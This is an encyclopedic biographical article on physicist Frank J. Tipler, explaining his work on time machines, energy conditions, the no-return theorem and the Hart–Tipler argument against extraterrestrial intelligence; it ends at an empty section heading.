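# Frank J. Tipler: his career from general relativity to the Omega Point

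## MIT, Maryland and the thesis on time machines, 1965–1976

Frank J. Tipler (born 1947) is an American mathematical physicist who joined Tulane University in New Orleans in 1981. He began with technical work on time machines and singularities in Einstein's theory of gravity. Later, in books for the general public, he argued that physics implies that God exists and that the dead will be resurrected. His career is unusual because he presents this theology as a consequence of the physics.

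In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter and energy curve four-dimensional spacetime. Each point of spacetime is an event, a particular place at a particular moment. The paths of light leaving an event in every direction form its light cone. Because nothing travels faster than light, a traveller's path from the event must stay inside the cone. Far from all matter, the cones are parallel and everyone's future points the same way, but gravity tilts them. If the cones tilt far enough around a loop, a traveller can move forward in time at every step, always slower than light, and still return to the starting event. Such a path is a closed timelike curve, and physicists call the existence of one causality violation.

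A singularity is an edge of spacetime where the path of a particle or light ray ends, whether or not the density there is infinite. A closed universe has a finite volume of space, much as the surface of a ball has a finite area. In the models Tipler later relied on, such a universe expands and then recollapses.

Tipler grew up in Andalusia, a small farming town in southern Alabama. By his own account, he decided to become an astrophysicist at five because he was fascinated by the rocket scientist Wernher von Braun. He studied physics at MIT from 1965 to 1969, where, he writes, he first learned of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and of the singularity theorems of Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking. Penrose and Hawking had found a way to prove, without solving Einstein's equations case by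 case, that singularities occur. They made a mild assumption about matter, called an energy condition (for instance that its energy density is never negative), and reasoned about which events can send signals to which. Global general relativity is the study of spacetime as a whole by such methods, and Tipler made his early career in it.

Tipler worked on his doctorate at the University of Maryland from 1969 to 1976. His adviser, Dieter Brill, had been a student of John Wheeler (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Dieter Rudolf Brill*), who later employed Tipler. The dissertation was titled *Causality Violation in General Relativity* (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Frank Jennings Tipler*). Brill had worked on a related subject. *Exotic solutions in General Relativity* (Lobo 2008) recounts that he and a colleague, Graves, studied the tunnel inside an electrically charged black hole and found that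 its throat pulsates but never pinches off. Wheeler and Robert Fuller showed that the tunnel in an uncharged black hole pinches shut before any signal can cross it, which preserves causality.

### The rotating cylinder

In 1974, two years before his degree, Tipler published a four-page paper, *Rotating Cylinders and the Possibility of Global Causality Violation*, about the object now called the Tipler cylinder. Willem van Stockum had solved Einstein's equations in 1936 for an infinitely long cylinder of dust that spins fast enough for centrifugal force to balance its own gravity. Tipler worked out what such a cylinder does to cause and effect in the empty space outside it.

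The argument starts from the metric, the formula that converts small steps in the coordinates into physical intervals. A negative squared interval belongs to a step slower than light, zero to a light ray, and a positive value to a step that no traveller can take. With t for time, r for distance from the axis, φ for the angle around it and z for position along it, Lobo (2010), in *Closed timelike curves and causality violation*, writes the metric of a steadily rotating cylinder as

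ds² = −F dt² + 2M dφ dt + L dφ² + H (dr² + dz²),

where F, M, L and H depend on r alone. The term with M mixes time with rotation and expresses frame dragging, the way a spinning mass pulls the surrounding space round with it. For time travel the important function is L. Hold t, r and z fixed and go once round the axis: the squared length of that circle is (2π)²L. In flat space L is r² and the circle is an ordinary one. Where L is negative, the circle is a slower-than-light path that returns to its own starting event.

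Light rays that circle the axis show how the light cones tilt. Setting ds² to zero for these rays gives two values of dφ/dt, one for each direction. As L falls towards zero, one value grows without limit, so the coordinate time light takes to complete a circle in that direction falls to zero. Beyond the radius where L reaches zero, the cones tip so far that a traveller circling in that direction can move towards smaller t.

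Inside the dust, L = r²(1 − ω²r²), with ω the angular velocity and c = 1. This stays positive as long as r is less than 1/ω, and so one might expect any cylinder of radius R with ωR below 1 to be harmless. The vacuum outside is less forgiving. Once ωR exceeds 1/2, the exterior function is

L = R r sin(3β + γ) / (2 sin 2β cos β),

where s = √(4ω²R² − 1), β = arctan s and γ = s ln(r/R). At the surface this agrees with the interior value, R²(1 − ω²R²), as it must. But γ keeps growing with distance, and a sine whose argument keeps growing turns negative sooner or later. At or below 1/2 there is no sine in the formula, and L stays positive everywhere outside.

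For ωR between 1/2 and 1 the first zero of L comes where 3β + γ = π, and therefore at

r = R · exp[(π − 3 arctan s)/s].

If ωR = 0.707, then 4ω²R² = 2 and s = 1. Arctan s is then π/4, the exponent is also π/4, and the closed timelike curves begin at about 2.2R. Lobo prints this radius without the exponential, which would put it at 0.79R, inside the dust, where L is still positive. *Analysis of geometries with closed timelike curves* (2010) takes its exterior metric from Tipler's paper, and that metric confirms the exponential form. With slower rotation, the curves begin farther out, at about 8R for ωR = 0.6 and about 57R for ωR = 0.55, and they recede to infinity as ωR approaches 1/2.

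Because the sine keeps changing sign with distance, shells that permit circular time travel alternate with shells that do not. In the worked case, L becomes positive again at about 51R and negative again at about 1,170R. *Pathologies of van Stockum dust/Tipler's time machine* describes this pattern. A single shell that permits time travel makes it possible throughout the spacetime, because a traveller can fly out to it, circle the cylinder and fly home. Light circling at 10.5R goes back in time by about 4.4R per lap, or 0.15 milliseconds for a cylinder ten kilometres in radius. A traveller is slower and so goes back somewhat less per lap, but can make any number of laps. Tipler therefore concluded that a closed timelike line can connect any two events in the cylinder's field.

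A traveller with moving parts may be unable to follow a closed timelike curve consistently. Nolan (2021), in *Motion of a gyroscope on a closed timelike curve*, showed that a gyroscope carried once round such a curve generally returns pointing in a new direction. Because it returns to the same event, it would have to point in both directions at once. Nolan concludes that classical physics almost never allows a consistent history in this case. This is an objection to using the curves, but the equations still allow them to exist.

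The dust has positive density throughout, so none of this needs exotic matter. On the axis of the ten-kilometre cylinder, the density is about 10¹⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, roughly that of a neutron star's core. The cylinder turns about 3,400 times a second. According to *The rigidly rotating relativistic dust cylinder* (1980), closed timelike lines can occur at physically possible densities and radii.

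Spacetime around an infinite cylinder is not asymptotically flat, which means that it does not approach the flat spacetime of special relativity far from the cylinder. Lobo reports that the solution is usually considered unphysical for this reason. Tipler suggested that the result for the infinite cylinder makes it plausible that a finite one would also act as a time machine, but he did not prove that it would. The field near the middle of a very long cylinder ought to resemble van Stockum's, so the idea has some basis, but dust has no pressure, and nothing would stop a finite column from collapsing along its length.

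### The theorem of 1976

The rotating black hole that Roy Kerr described in 1963 is a finite object whose equations contain closed timelike curves, which lie close to a ring-shaped singularity. In his dissertation, Tipler gave a general reason to expect such curves and singularities to occur together. In his own summary, he proved that creating a time machine would "necessarily result in singularities in the laboratory". He published the theorem in *Physical Review Letters* in 1976 and extended it in *Annals of Physics* in 1977.

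Graham and Olum (2007), in *Achronal averaged null energy condition*, call this the first use of global techniques to rule out causality violation. With Tipler's original energy condition put back into their restatement, the premises are these:

- Spacetime is asymptotically flat. This makes the machine a local affair and excludes the infinite cylinder.
- No observer anywhere measures a negative energy density (the weak energy condition).
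- Every light ray meets some matter or tidal force along its way (the generic condition).
- There is an initial moment, a surface S cutting across space, whose state settles what distant observers will see, at least at first.
- Closed timelike curves appear later than S, in a region that can still send signals to those observers.

It follows that some light ray comes to an end, which is to say that spacetime contains a singularity.

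The proof is by contradiction. The state on S determines events only up to a boundary, the Cauchy horizon. Closed timelike curves must lie beyond it, because someone tracing such a curve backwards could go round forever without meeting S. The horizon consists of light rays, and Tipler showed that at least one of them never leaves it. If there were no singularity, this ray would continue forever. Because it lies in the horizon, no slower-than-light trip could connect any two of its points. But matter and tidal forces focus light, and where energy is never negative, nothing undoes the focusing. Neighbouring rays would then meet the ray at two points, making a slower-than-light trip between some of its points possible. This contradiction shows that the ray cannot continue forever.

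This result counts against Tipler's own suggestion of two years earlier. If someone builds a finite cylinder out of ordinary matter and spins it up from normal initial conditions, either no closed timelike curves appear or a singularity forms with them. The 1976 paper also filled a gap in black hole theory. Proofs that a black hole's mass, spin and charge determine its exterior had assumed, without proof, that no causality violation occurs there. Tipler showed that this assumption is justified for a physically realistic, nonsingular black hole.

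In the 1977 extension, Tipler considered the reverse possibility, that time travel might prevent singularities. Hawking and Penrose had assumed in their 1970 theorem that causality holds everywhere, which nobody can check. As Maeda and Ishibashi explain in *Causality violation and singularities*, Tipler replaced this with the assumption that if a Cauchy horizon forms, the energy density on at least one of its rays stays above zero all the way back to where the horizon begins. The reasoning is that something massive must be there to tip the light cones. He also assumed an initial surface of infinite extent and a trapped surface, one from which even outgoing light converges. A singularity then follows whether or not causality fails. Maeda and Ishibashi regard the energy condition as essential to Tipler's result and replace it with restrictions on the region where causality fails.

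### The premises under dispute

In 1992 Hawking proved a companion theorem in *Chronology protection conjecture*. He defined building a time machine in a finite region more precisely, requiring that the rays of the Cauchy horizon, followed into the past, enter a bounded region and stay there rather than coming from infinity or a singularity. He assumed that the initial surface is infinite instead of assuming the generic condition. Under these assumptions, no such horizon can form unless energy is negative somewhere. In *Energy-Momentum Restrictions on the Creation of Gott Time Machines* (1994), Carroll, Farhi and colleagues point out that Taub-NUT space, a known spacetime, escapes both theorems because it is a closed universe free of tidal forces.

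The generic condition also fails in every flat spacetime, as Zhang (2026) observes in *A no-go theorem for closed timelike curves in globally null-foliated spacetimes*. Zhang's example, flat spacetime rolled up along the direction of a light ray, contains closed light rays, but Tipler's theorem does not apply to it. This gap matters little in practice, since any laboratory contains matter. Minguzzi (2014), in *Area theorem and smoothness of compact Cauchy horizons*, narrowed it further by proving that compact Cauchy horizons cannot form in a non-empty spacetime if its matter obeys a somewhat stronger energy condition.

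The energy condition matters far more. Familiar kinds of classical matter satisfy it, but quantum fields can have a negative energy density, as happens between two metal plates in the Casimir effect. Even the average along a whole light ray can be negative, for example around a black hole. Graham and Olum therefore require a non-negative average only along rays where no slower-than-light path connects any two points, and only where the quantum energy and the curvature of spacetime are consistent with each other. Tipler's proof still works under this weaker condition, because the ray in the horizon is of this kind. The condition is a conjecture. Graham and Olum know of no violation, but in one class of calculated cases they could not tell whether the rays were of the relevant kind.

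Hawking preferred an argument that needed no energy condition. Close to the horizon, light rays almost close up on themselves, and he argued that the energy of the quantum vacuum then grows without limit and destroys the time machine before anyone can use it. He called his view the chronology protection conjecture, and offered as experimental support that we have not been "invaded by hordes of tourists from the future". Kim and Thorne had found the same growth in energy in a wormhole model, but thought that quantum gravity might stop it while the disturbance was still too small to measure. Hawking replied that their measure of distance to the horizon depended on the observer, and that a proper cut-off would leave a disturbance large enough to change the spacetime completely. Neither side could prove its case without a theory of quantum gravity.

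Tipler's theorem implies that a time machine would be accompanied by a singularity, but it does not rule out time machines. Carroll and colleagues note that one would like to assume that any closed timelike curves formed in this way stay hidden inside a black hole, but that nobody has proved it. They also cite Amos Ori's argument that the singularities need not prevent a time machine. Ori and Yoav Soen later designed a spacetime in which closed causal curves lie on the boundary of a region of normal causality, all inside a larger region where the energy density is positive. In response, *The Ori-Soen time machine* argues that the causality violation originates outside the region of positive energy.

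Carroll and colleagues also object, fairly, that the theorems do not specify what will go wrong with a given attempt. They studied Richard Gott's machine, in which two infinitely long cosmic strings, thin threads of very dense energy, rush past each other. They worked in a simplified world with two dimensions of space and no black holes or gravitational waves, and found that an open universe with a normal total momentum never contains enough energy to get the strings moving fast enough. Gerard 't Hooft showed that a closed universe of this kind shrinks to nothing before closed timelike curves can form. Carroll and colleagues doubted that either mechanism applies to the real world. According to *Minkowski time travel*, whether anyone could create such curves is still an open question.

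## Postdoctoral posts and the move to Tulane, 1976–1987

After his doctorate, Tipler held three temporary research posts in five years. From 1976 to 1979 he was a research mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked with Abraham Taub, a former postdoc of John von Neumann. In 1979 he was a research fellow at Oxford with Dennis Sciama, who had supervised Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees. In the same year John Wheeler, who had supervised Richard Feynman, hired him at the University of Texas at Austin, where he stayed until 1981. The dates come from the reference entry *Tipler, Frank J(ennings), (III)* and the supervisors from Tipler's CV.

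A common short biography, such as the one in Closer to Truth's *Frank Tipler*, merges these posts and places Taub, Sciama and Wheeler all at Texas, along with the physicist Rainer Sachs, who is not on Tipler's list. By Tipler's account, only Wheeler was there. Tipler edited *Essays in General Relativity: A Festschrift for Abraham H. Taub* (1980) and wrote a chapter for it.

Tipler moved to Tulane in 1981, but sources differ on his first rank there. He writes that he became Professor of Mathematical Physics that year. According to Closer to Truth, he was an associate professor from 1981 and a full professor from 1987. The second account is more specific, and the two agree if Tipler was using "professor" loosely, as Americans often do for any rank. He was also a visiting fellow at the University of Sussex in 1985.

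### Averaging the energy condition

The thesis theorem on time machines had depended on an energy condition, and at Berkeley Tipler asked how far he could weaken such conditions. The physics comes down to one equation. Imagine a small cloud of particles in free fall, at rest in a fluid of energy density ρ and pressure p. Let θ be the fractional rate at which the cloud's volume grows, and σ² a measure of how fast its shape distorts. With τ for time on the particles' own clocks, and c = 1, the Raychaudhuri equation is

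dθ/dτ = −θ²/3 − σ² − 4πG(ρ + 3p).

The first two terms can only lower θ. If ρ + 3p is never negative, the third can only lower it too, and this is the precise sense in which gravity attracts. A cloud that has started to shrink must then reach zero volume within a time 3/|θ|. A cloud shrinking at 30 per cent a second, for example, has at most ten seconds before its volume reaches zero and its particles' paths cross. Hawking and Penrose based their 1970 singularity theorem on this focusing. The focusing relies on a requirement on matter called the strong energy condition, which in its original form applies at every point of spacetime.

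In *Energy Conditions and Spacetime Singularities* (1978), Tipler replaced this point-by-point condition with one on the total along a path. According to *Geodesic focusing, energy conditions and singularities* (1987), he required only that an integral be non-negative over long enough stretches. The cloud can then cross a region where ρ + 3p is negative, and spread for a while, as long as attraction elsewhere on its path makes up for it. The 1987 paper weakened the requirement further, so that an integral need only be non-negative periodically.

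Tipler showed that the Hawking–Penrose theorem still holds if the strong energy condition is true only on average, provided that no observer measures a negative energy density. In a closed universe, the averaged strong energy condition alone implies a singularity. He also extended Penrose's earlier theorem, which had covered only spatially infinite universes, to closed ones, except where space is a three-sphere or a three-sphere with some of its points identified.

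Physicists still average energy conditions, mainly because of quantum theory. Fliss (2026) explains in *Modave lectures on energy conditions in quantum field theory and semi-classical gravity* that every quantum field theory violates every energy condition that applies point by point. A theorem that assumes such a condition therefore cannot establish anything with certainty about real matter, whereas an averaged condition may hold despite local violations.

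Zhang and Zhou (2026) apply this method in *How much averaged null energy must an anisotropic bounce violate?*, citing Tipler's 1978 papers for the classical form of the argument. They consider universes with flat space that expands at different rates in different directions. A thin bundle of light rays obeys an equation much like the one above, with the energy that the light encounters in place of ρ + 3p. Integrating this equation along a ray that never ends, they find that the total energy is at most −J/(8πG), where J, which cannot be negative, is the squared expansion and distortion that the bundle accumulates. So if a changing universe of this kind has no singularity that ends its light rays, the average energy must be negative along every ray, except perhaps in four directions.

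*Open case for a closed universe* (2025) rules out nonsingular flat universes that change with time and obey this averaged condition on light rays, but Zhang and Zhou note that closed universes can satisfy it without having a singularity. This is consistent with Tipler's result for closed universes because he averaged a different quantity. The condition for light concerns ρ + p, which can be positive while ρ + 3p is negative and gravity repels.

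### Is time "not relative"?

Tipler and the Berkeley mathematician Jerrold Marsden used the same quantity θ for another purpose in *Maximal Hypersurfaces and Foliations of Constant Mean Curvature in General Relativity* (1980). A slice is a choice of "now" across the whole of space. If particles leave it at right angles, their θ at each point is the slice's mean curvature there, up to a choice of sign. On most slices θ varies from place to place, but the paper studies those on which it is constant, so that space expands at the same rate everywhere on them. In a universe that expands and recollapses, θ can serve as a clock because it falls from a huge positive value near the start, through zero when the universe is largest, to a huge negative value near the end.

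Tipler describes the result much more boldly. He writes that Wheeler hired him to extend a 1978 proof that "time is not relative" in Einstein's theory, because there is a single preferred state of rest. Part of this is right. In a closed universe where gravity attracts, every term in the Raychaudhuri equation lowers θ, so a later slice should have a lower value than an earlier one, and two different slices cannot share a nonzero value. Rendall (1996), in *Constant mean curvature foliations in cosmological spacetimes*, says that such slices offer a possible "preferred time coordinate". The geometry fixes this coordinate, so nobody has to choose it by convention.

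Uniqueness does not guarantee that the slices exist, but Gerhardt (1983), in *H-Surfaces in Lorentzian Manifolds*, proved that they do in universes with suitable singularities at both ends. For closed universes with attractive gravity in general, Rendall could offer only conjectures, with proofs in special cases. Burnett and Rendall (1996) proved one such case in *Existence of maximal hypersurfaces in some spherically symmetric spacetimes*. They showed, for two simple types of matter, that if a spherically symmetric universe has one slice of constant mean curvature, such slices fill the whole spacetime.

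Robert Bartnik found a closed universe with attractive gravity that has no slice of constant mean curvature. *Cosmological spacetimes not covered by a constant mean curvature slicing* describes others that have some of these slices, but not enough to fill the spacetime. The slice with θ = 0, the moment of greatest expansion, is rarer still. *Vacuum Space-Times That Admit No Maximal Slice* (1986) proves that for most closed shapes of space, an empty universe never has one.

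Even where the slices exist, "time is not relative" is an overstatement. Marsden and Tipler's work supports only the claim that some closed universes have a preferred cosmic time. In relativity, the laws of physics favour no state of motion, but a particular universe can still have a natural standard of rest, such as the one the matter in ours provides. The slicing is likewise a feature of a particular universe. A physicist in a closed laboratory cannot detect it, and moving clocks still disagree. Flat, infinite spacetime obeys the same laws but has no unique slicing of this kind, because every observer in steady motion has a "now" with θ = 0 and the geometry favours none of them.

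### The no-return theorem

In 1979 Tipler published a three-page paper in *Nature*, *General Relativity, Thermodynamics, and the Poincaré Cycle*, on whether the universe could repeat itself. Henri Poincaré had shown that in Newtonian physics a confined system must do so. Tipler (1994) gives the short proof in *The Physics of Immortality*. Each possible state of the system, meaning the positions and momenta of all its particles, is represented by a point in a space of states. As the states in a small region U of this space evolve, the region changes shape but, by a theorem of Joseph Liouville, keeps the same volume. If the system is confined and its energy is fixed, its possible states have a finite total volume, so among the images of U after successive time steps, two must overlap. Tracing both back by the same number of steps, until the earlier one is U itself, shows that some state that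 began in U returns to U.

A gas that starts in one corner of a sealed box will therefore return almost exactly to that corner, given enough time. Ernst Zermelo used this to argue against the second law of thermodynamics, according to which disorder never decreases. Tipler proves that recurrence also occurs outside Newtonian physics. A system that jumps at random among finitely many states, each reachable from every other, visits all of them infinitely often with probability one. The wave function of a confined quantum system with an upper limit on its energy also returns arbitrarily close to its earlier form.

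General relativity gives the opposite answer, under these premises:

- Space is closed, and the state of the universe on any one slice determines its whole history.
- Gravity attracts, in the sense that the strong energy condition gives to the word.
- Every free-fall path meets some matter or tidal force along the way.
- Matter evolves in a unique and stable way from its initial state, and the Einstein equations contain it in a fairly simple form.

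Under the first three, the universe can never return to exactly the same state. With the fourth, it cannot even come arbitrarily close. Tipler measures how close two slices are by adding up, over all of space, the differences in their geometry, its rate of change, and the matter fields. For any slice, all others outside its immediate neighbourhood must differ from it by at least some fixed positive amount. A recollapsing universe passes through most sizes twice, but in different states, because it is expanding the first time and contracting the second.

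Tipler assumes, for contradiction, that history repeats exactly. An endless series of identical slices then extends into the past and future. Between a slice far in the past and one far in the future, some path takes the longest time, as measured by a clock carried along it, and a particle in free fall follows that path. Tipler picks pairs of slices that are further and further apart. Because space is closed, the longest paths between them cannot run off to infinity, and they approach a single free-fall path with no beginning or end. But, as in the thesis theorem, attraction must focus the neighbours of an endless path until they cross it at two points. A path that continues beyond both points is not the longest between its ends, just as an arc of a great circle on the Earth is not the shortest route once it passes the point opposite its start. This contradicts Tipler's choice of the longest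 paths. For states that nearly repeat, he uses the stability premise to construct a similar series of slices and reaches the same contradiction.

The third premise, which requires matter or tidal forces, is needed to exclude an empty, flat universe that closes up on itself and never changes, and so repeats at every moment. Gregory Galloway published a second proof in 1984, and later cosmologists have accepted the theorem. *The Copernican Principle in Compact Spacetimes* cites it for the claim that Poincaré recurrence does not occur where ρ + 3p is positive.

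It is unclear whether the theorem applies to the actual universe. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) objects that it covers only closed universes, while observations favour an open one. This objection is not decisive, because the theorem requires only that space be finite, and even a flat universe can be finite if it closes up like a torus.

The second premise is more doubtful. Fliss shows that even a simple classical field with mass can violate the strong energy condition, and according to the University of Mississippi's *Energy Conditions*, observations suggest that the universe has violated it at some time since galaxies formed. The expansion of space is accelerating, which requires ρ + 3p to be negative overall. Tipler's 1978 averaging could accommodate a temporary acceleration, but not a permanent one. The no-return theorem therefore does not rule out history repeating itself, though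 this does not mean that it will.

The theorem gave Tipler grounds to think that the future would be new, which removed an objection to lasting progress. If every state of the universe came back, whatever life achieved would eventually be undone and done again. He places the result in a chapter of *The Physics of Immortality* called "Progress Against the Eternal Return and the Heat Death". In the preface, he gives a more general reason for his turn to the far future. Global general relativity treats spacetime as a whole, and "the future comprises almost all of space and time", so he argues that a specialist in the field cannot reasonably study only the part that we can see.

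### Standing at Tulane

At Tulane, Tipler held a joint appointment in mathematics and physics. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists two doctoral students, Jules Mollere in 1987 and Hapu Wijesundera in 1995. In his CV, which goes up to 2007, Tipler counts 58 refereed journal papers, including eight in *Nature*, two in *Physical Review Letters* and one in *Science*. He wrote nine of those eleven alone. The twelve papers he lists there as his most important include the 1978 paper on energy conditions and the 1979 paper on recurrence, but not the paper with Marsden.

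In *He thinks physics proves Christianity*, a review of Tipler's 2007 book, Appleyard quotes Tipler as saying that his salary is "some 40 percent lower than the average for a full professor at Tulane" because of his religious beliefs. Appleyard doubts that belief in God alone would lower a physicist's pay, but thinks that identifying God with a singularity might.

Tipler continued his technical work long after he became known for theology. In 1999 he published a paper in the *Astrophysical Journal* on how far from Earth the general expansion of the universe takes over from local motions, and in 2005 a long article in *Reports on Progress in Physics*. In 2014 he argued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that quantum mechanics involves no faster-than-light influence under the many-worlds interpretation, an argument he had first made in a 2000 preprint. Penguin Random House's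 *Frank J. Tipler* and his own page for the post both describe him as a professor at Tulane who lives in New Orleans. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear from them whether he still holds the chair in 2026, the year he turned 79.

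## Alien intelligence and the anthropic principle: the work with John Barrow

Tipler's early theorems do not distinguish living matter from any other kind. He turned to intelligent life in 1979, the year of the no-return theorem, when he submitted *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* to the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*. The journal published it in 1980, and a Catalan magazine published a translation, *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, in 1981. Carl Sagan, Frank Drake and other astronomers were then calling for a radio search for alien signals. Tipler argued that our galaxy has no other civilisations to detect, because machines from even one older civilisation would have reached the solar system long ago. Michael Hart had made a similar argument about living colonists in 1975, and astronomers now call the idea the Hart–Tipler conjecture.

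### The argument of 1980

The argument has four premises:

- A civilisation that can send radio signals between the stars can also build a von Neumann probe, or will be able to within a few centuries.
- At least one such civilisation would launch a probe.
- The probe's descendants would reach every star in the Galaxy in a time that is short compared with the Galaxy's age.
- No such probe is in the solar system.

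A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them on to other stars. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a self-copying machine is possible in theory. Tipler proposed that a computer with human-level intelligence would control the probe, and wrote that most experts expected such computers within a century. He thought rocketry was already good enough to start exploring the Galaxy, and that only the lack of these computers prevented it. On arrival, the probe would mine asteroids and comets, copy itself and its rocket, and then study the system and report home. It could also synthesise a fertilised egg of its makers' species from stored genetic data, and robots would raise the child.

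The physicist Jonathan Katz attacked this first premise in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a set of letters that *Physics Today* printed in March 1982. Katz wrote that no existing machine was at all intelligent, and none was closer to reproducing itself than an abacus. His remark about intelligence has dated badly, but the one about reproduction has held up better because nobody has yet built a machine that can turn raw asteroid material into a working copy of itself.

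For the third premise, Tipler first assumed only the rockets of his own day. A craft that swings past Jupiter and fires its engine close to the Sun could leave the solar system at about 90 kilometres a second, or 0.0003 of the speed of light (c). It would take between 10,000 and 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars, and its descendants would cover the Galaxy in about 300 million years. With faster rockets, the time it takes to build each new generation of probes also matters. At 0.05c, a probe crosses the five light years between neighbouring stars in 100 years. If it spends another 100 years making copies, the frontier advances five light years every 200 years and crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 4 million years. Tipler took the Galaxy to be between 11 and 18 billion years old.

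In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) estimated that existing rockets could reach the nearest star in 40,000 years and cross the Galaxy in 100 million years. These figures are inconsistent, because a probe that takes 40,000 years to travel four light years moves at about 10⁻⁴ c and would need nearly a billion years to cross the Galaxy. His argument holds despite the error, since a billion years is a small part of the Galaxy's age.

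The second premise, about motives, drew most of the criticism. Tipler argued that almost any reason for sending radio signals is a better reason for sending a probe. A probe's makers need not guess which frequency the aliens use, and they learn about other stars even if nobody lives there. If all else failed, the probe could put a thousand-mile "Drink Coca-Cola" sign into orbit round the aliens' planet. The makers would also pay for only the first few probes, which could travel slowly and carry plans for a faster model to be built at the first star. Exploring the Galaxy would then cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

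Drake replied in *Physics Today* that nobody would pay for results due in 100,000 years, and that a probe fast enough to report within a century would use as much energy as the United States produces in a hundred years. Tipler answered that Drake had overestimated the cost of the fast probe by a factor of at least a hundred, because nuclear explosions could drive it more cheaply than power stations. He now estimated that the slow probe would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford also objected to the long wait, arguing that no human society has ever planned research on such a timescale. Tipler had already noted that the first civilisation to broadcast would also wait thousands or perhaps millions of years for an answer. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to transmit, but a society that only listens is not committed to waiting.

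Tipler admitted that the fourth premise is not certain, because advanced beings could hide. He suggested looking for the waste heat of their machines in the asteroid belt. Thomas McDonough of the Planetary Society, which supported the radio search, wrote in 1988 that astronomers should cover more than half of the possible frequencies, directions and other signal properties before taking seriously the idea that intelligence is rare.

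Tipler used the four premises to estimate the number of civilisations in the Galaxy. About 10¹¹ stars in the Galaxy are old enough to have produced a civilisation whose probes would be here by now, and apparently none has. The chance that a given star does so is therefore at most about 10⁻¹¹, and the expected number of civilisations in the Galaxy is at most one, our own. John Willburn, another *Physics Today* correspondent, called this circular. Tipler replied that if his premises are true, the absence of probes amounts to having surveyed all those stars and found no other civilisation. The reply is correct, but it makes the estimate depend entirely on the second premise, because a galaxy full of civilisations that stay at home would look the same from here.

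### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman aimed their reply, *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), mainly at that premise. They argued that no wise civilisation would build self-copying probes, because the probes could get out of control. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports that, with unchecked exponential growth, the descendants of one machine could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into copies of themselves within 2 million years. According to *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), Sagan and Newman also feared copying errors and expected intelligent beings to agree on a moratorium.

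Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) points out that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster copying than Tipler had. Tipler's probes were designed to make the copies they needed and then do research, so the 2-million-year figure applies to a probe that has malfunctioned.

Tipler had foreseen the malfunction in 1980 and offered three answers. Engineers could integrate the controlling program so closely with the rest that a copy without it would not work. The probes could found colonies of their makers' species, which would destroy any probes that malfunctioned. And the makers might not mind losing control, because a machine with human-level intelligence would be a person and an heir to their civilisation, with the same right to freedom. He returned to this third answer in 1986 and compared limits on the reproduction of intelligent machines to racial discrimination.

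Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, defends the first answer by comparing probes to cells. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, one for each star, while a human body undergoes about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. The comparison supports the answer only if a probe copies itself at least as reliably as a cell does. Wiley thinks engineers would do far better than evolution, but there is no record of such machines to check this against.

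Even if most civilisations are as cautious as Sagan and Newman supposed, one exception in billions of years is enough to fill the Galaxy, which is the main weakness of their reply. Their other objections included the suggestion that probes diffuse slowly and unevenly, leaving gaps, and that we might live in one. This objection challenges the third premise and does not depend on agreement among aliens. It applies better to living settlers, who must find suitable planets, than to machines that can use any asteroid.

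### Kipping's cosmological version

In 1981 Tipler extended his conclusion from the Galaxy to the whole universe, as *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) recounts. This is a much larger claim, because probes must then cross the space between galaxies while the expansion of the universe carries the galaxies apart. Tipler never published a calculation that allowed for the expansion. S. Jay Olson did so in 2015, and Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reduced the problem to three parameters: the rate λ at which an average galaxy gives rise to a spreading technology, the speed u at which it spreads, and the earliest time t₁ at which one can appear. Kipping calls the spread an infection. The fraction of galaxies infected by time t is

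f = 1 − exp{ −λ(t − t₁) − (4π/3) n λ u³ ∫ [ ∫ dt″/a(t″) ]³ dt′ }.

Here n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and a is the scale factor, which measures how far the universe has expanded. The outer integral runs over every starting time t′ from t₁ to t, and the inner one from t′ to t.

The inner integral, multiplied by u, is the distance that a front starting at t′ has covered by time t, allowing for the expansion of the universe. A sphere of that radius around our galaxy contains every place from which the front could have reached us. Multiplying the sphere's volume by nλ gives the rate at which fronts begin inside it, and the outer integral adds these up over time. The first term covers infections that start in our galaxy. The two terms add up to the expected number of infections to reach one galaxy, and the chance of escaping them all is e raised to minus that number.

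Kipping first assumes that infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, since intelligence took about that long to evolve on Earth. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe is infected by today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced an infection. Close to the speed of light, one in a billion is enough, because the infected volume grows with the cube of the speed. If infections could not begin until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in 240,000 must have produced one for half the universe to be infected at the slower speed. Because the exponent is proportional to the rate λ, a tenfold increase in the rate raises the infected fraction from 50 to 99.9 per cent.

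The simplicity comes from the strong assumptions that galaxies give rise to infections at a constant rate, that the fronts never slow down or die out, and that an infected galaxy never again produces observers like us. The result therefore limits only technologies that spread without end, so aliens who stay at home or stop after a few thousand stars could be common.

Another difficulty is that we could not have evolved in an infected galaxy, so finding ourselves in a clean one may tell us little about how many others are infected, as Kipping acknowledges. Under the self-indication assumption, a rule of anthropic reasoning that favours universes with more observers, we should even expect infections. If observers arise in proportion to λ, the number in clean galaxies is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant, and is greatest when 63 per cent of the universe is infected.

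In 2007 Tipler offered evidence other than our own existence, noting that astronomers have never seen intelligent beings dismantling a galaxy. This counts against slow expansion fronts, which we should see before they reach us, but much less against fronts moving at nearly the speed of light, which would arrive soon after their light did.

### John Barrow and the fate of closed universes

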